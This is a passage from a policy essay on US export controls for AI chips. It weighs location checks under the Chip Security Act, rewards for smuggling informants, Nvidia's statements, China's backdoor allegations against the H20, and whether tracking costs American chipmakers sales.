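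In November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule without waiting for Congress, to close what Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes as a loophole for AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports new Commerce rules on remote access to GPU servers that concern Malaysia and Singapore in particular. A location check cannot detect remote use.

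### Paying informers

In May 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which relies on whistleblowers instead of devices. It would set up a Commerce Department programme to reward people who report chip smuggling, funded by the resulting fines. The bill still needed House approval.

An informer can reveal a false customer, a forged lease or a plan to ship chips still in a warehouse, none of which a ping can detect. Informers need no new hardware, so they can also report on chips already sold. Several of the smuggling schemes prosecutors describe involved warehouse workers, brokers and logistics firms, any of whom might have talked for enough money.

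A tip is of little use if officials don't act on it effectively, and they didn't with Kumagai's letter about Toshiba Machine. A reward might have brought that letter sooner, but a share of the fine would have been a poor incentive, since a tenth of what the Tokyo court imposed on Toshiba Machine was about $1,570.

American penalties are far larger. Civil fines for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a reward of a tenth of the maximum fine on a $10 million shipment would be $2 million. But the fines are hard to collect, because a shell company in Malaysia may have no money left by the time anyone fines it, and a smuggler in China may never pay. Rewards should therefore work best against sellers with American assets, because their employees have the most to report and the government can seize those assets.

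Location checks and informers also make each other more useful. A missed ping gives officials a reason to ask questions but doesn't identify the people responsible. A tip does, but it may be malicious or wrong. MITI accepted a company's denial in 1986, and officials who had both kinds of evidence would have less reason to do so.

### What the chipmakers say, in public and in private

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of its AI chips being smuggled to China. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* presented the new bill as a challenge to prove it. By December 2026, Huang was telling senators that he believed smuggling happened.

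The industry's main public objection is technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia tells lawmakers something different in private. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, the company's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark. As a cosponsor of the bill, Foster has a reason to repeat it, but Nvidia's own location software makes his account easy to believe.

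The two statements can both be true. Nvidia may well be able to build a location check, even though nobody yet knows how often one would wrongly flag an honest owner. In a letter, trade associations asked for the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would validate the technology. But Nvidia could produce much of the missing evidence from the GPUs its software already covers, so the lack of evidence is a weak reason for Nvidia's own trade association to ask for years of delay.

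"Infeasible" is also a poor description of the bill. An exporter whose chips could not respond to pings might still comply through audits, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out would suit data centres that are kept offline. Audits cost money, and Commerce might not accept them in every case, but those objections concern who pays and who decides rather than whether compliance is feasible.

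Opponents have also fought the bill as part of a package of provisions on chips and China in the defence bill. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that in September the two companies were lobbying the White House to remove or soften these provisions, which include the AI Overwatch Act. In November Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill without measures that would harm the AI chip industry. The Overwatch Act directly threatens sales, so lobbying against the package shows little about how strongly the companies object to location checks.

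No large chipmaker appears to have endorsed the bill, although the Action Fund says industry leaders agree that smuggling needs urgent action. Nvidia has come closest in practice. Its announcement of 30 November 2026 made the location software compulsory for overseas neoclouds, and Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) says the tool can verify the identity and location of equipment for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it supported government and congressional limits on the types and numbers of chips that could go to sensitive countries.

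The timing suggests that political pressure was a major reason for this. Huang had resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, describes the questioning Huang faced in Congress after he returned eleven days later. A company can drop a policy it adopted under such pressure once the pressure eases, which is one argument for putting the requirement into law.

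### China's summons and the case against kill switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, its downgraded chip for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden means of access to a device, outside its owner's control. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had tracking or remote shutdown features.

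Nvidia denied it, and within a week it had published a broader argument against such features. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes it as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them to get in. Nvidia said that no secret backdoor is "good" and that all of them are vulnerabilities to be eliminated. It accepted optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

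The argument is stronger against a shut-off command than against an operating licence, because a thief could not use the licence's key to stop other people's chips. It barely applies to a disclosed location check. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that such a check is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, because it isn't secret and can't turn anything off. The landmark server does not need to read the owner's data or send the chip commands.

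That reply is right about what a ping does, but it doesn't fully address a Chinese buyer's worry about what could come later. A chip that accepts firmware signed by Nvidia could in principle receive a licence check in a later update. The August draft would let Commerce add stronger mechanisms within a few years, and Foster has announced a bill for operating licences. A buyer could therefore reasonably believe Nvidia's denial and still hesitate to buy.

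A commitment in law would reassure buyers more than another denial. Congress could forbid Commerce to require disablement under this Act, instead of merely not requiring it, and have outside researchers inspect the code that answers the pings. The ban would remove an option that some of the bill's supporters want to keep.

China's later steps went well beyond addressing the alleged backdoor. In August 2025 the authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to press reports at the time. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Such a rule favours domestic chipmakers over all foreign suppliers, whether or not the foreign chips can be tracked. It is unclear how far the security worry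 was sincere and how far it was a convenient reason for a policy China already wanted.

### Whether locks cost American chipmakers sales

Critics of the bill warn that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers whose chips have no tracking or locks. Japanese exporters similarly said that relocation locks made their small lathes uncompetitive. American chipmakers lost a great deal of business in China in 2025, but locks are unlikely to have been the cause, given the order of events.

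The first large loss to chipmakers came from the American government, which in April 2025 began to require export licences for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments in the quarter ending 27 April, though it did not say how much was due to the new rule. AMD expected the control on its chip to cost up to about $800 million. This was before the Chip Security Act was introduced and three months before the Chinese summons.

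Nvidia's H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April. It sold none to customers in China in the next quarter and about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, even though Washington had by then agreed to grant licences. The American rule mostly explains the drop in the second quarter. The failure to recover in the third is better evidence of Chinese reluctance, which Nvidia's finance chief attributed to geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

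Suspicion of hidden tracking may partly explain that reluctance. But the chips had no compulsory location check or known off-switch, so the figures cannot show how buyers would react to a real, published check. At most, they reflect the combined effect of a rumour and official pressure to buy Chinese chips.

Sales since then have been no easier to interpret. In January 2026 the US began reviewing exports of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial, after President Trump announced he would allow sales in return for a 25% fee, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Newsday reports that the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. A Chinese company that bought a domestic chip in 2026 might therefore have been avoiding the fee, the wait for a licence, its own government's displeasure or possible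 tracking, or it might have been unable to buy the American chip it wanted.

Some buyers in China pay smugglers a large premium for Nvidia's chips despite the regulator's warnings. They may care less about security than a state-owned bank would, and may expect to keep the chips offline.

Buyers outside China would provide a better test, because most can get American chips and few face a government campaign against buying them. Nvidia's new requirement to install the software applies to overseas neoclouds but not American ones, so orders from the two groups can be compared. If overseas orders fell by 10% over the following year while American orders held steady, that would support the critics. However, some of the drop could be due to the new rules on remote access, which arrived in the same month and affect some of the same customers, so that effect would have to be separated out. Nvidia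 could also ask the companies that left which suppliers they switched to.

A neocloud that dislikes Nvidia's software can now switch to AMD, but the Chip Security Act would require a mechanism on AMD's exported data-centre chips too. The remaining alternatives would be foreign chips. Huizenga's draft would require Commerce to compare these with American chips every year, and would let it extend American export rules to certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. If this extension failed and untracked foreign chips were undermining the law's goals, Commerce could waive the requirements.

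In return, the draft foresees faster licensing for exporters of chips with improved mechanisms, and larger shipments to more countries. Buyers in countries that now wait months for a licence might find chips whose location can be verified easier to get than other chips. Japan made a similar bargain with relocation locks when it allowed stock sales of locked machine tools to China and India.
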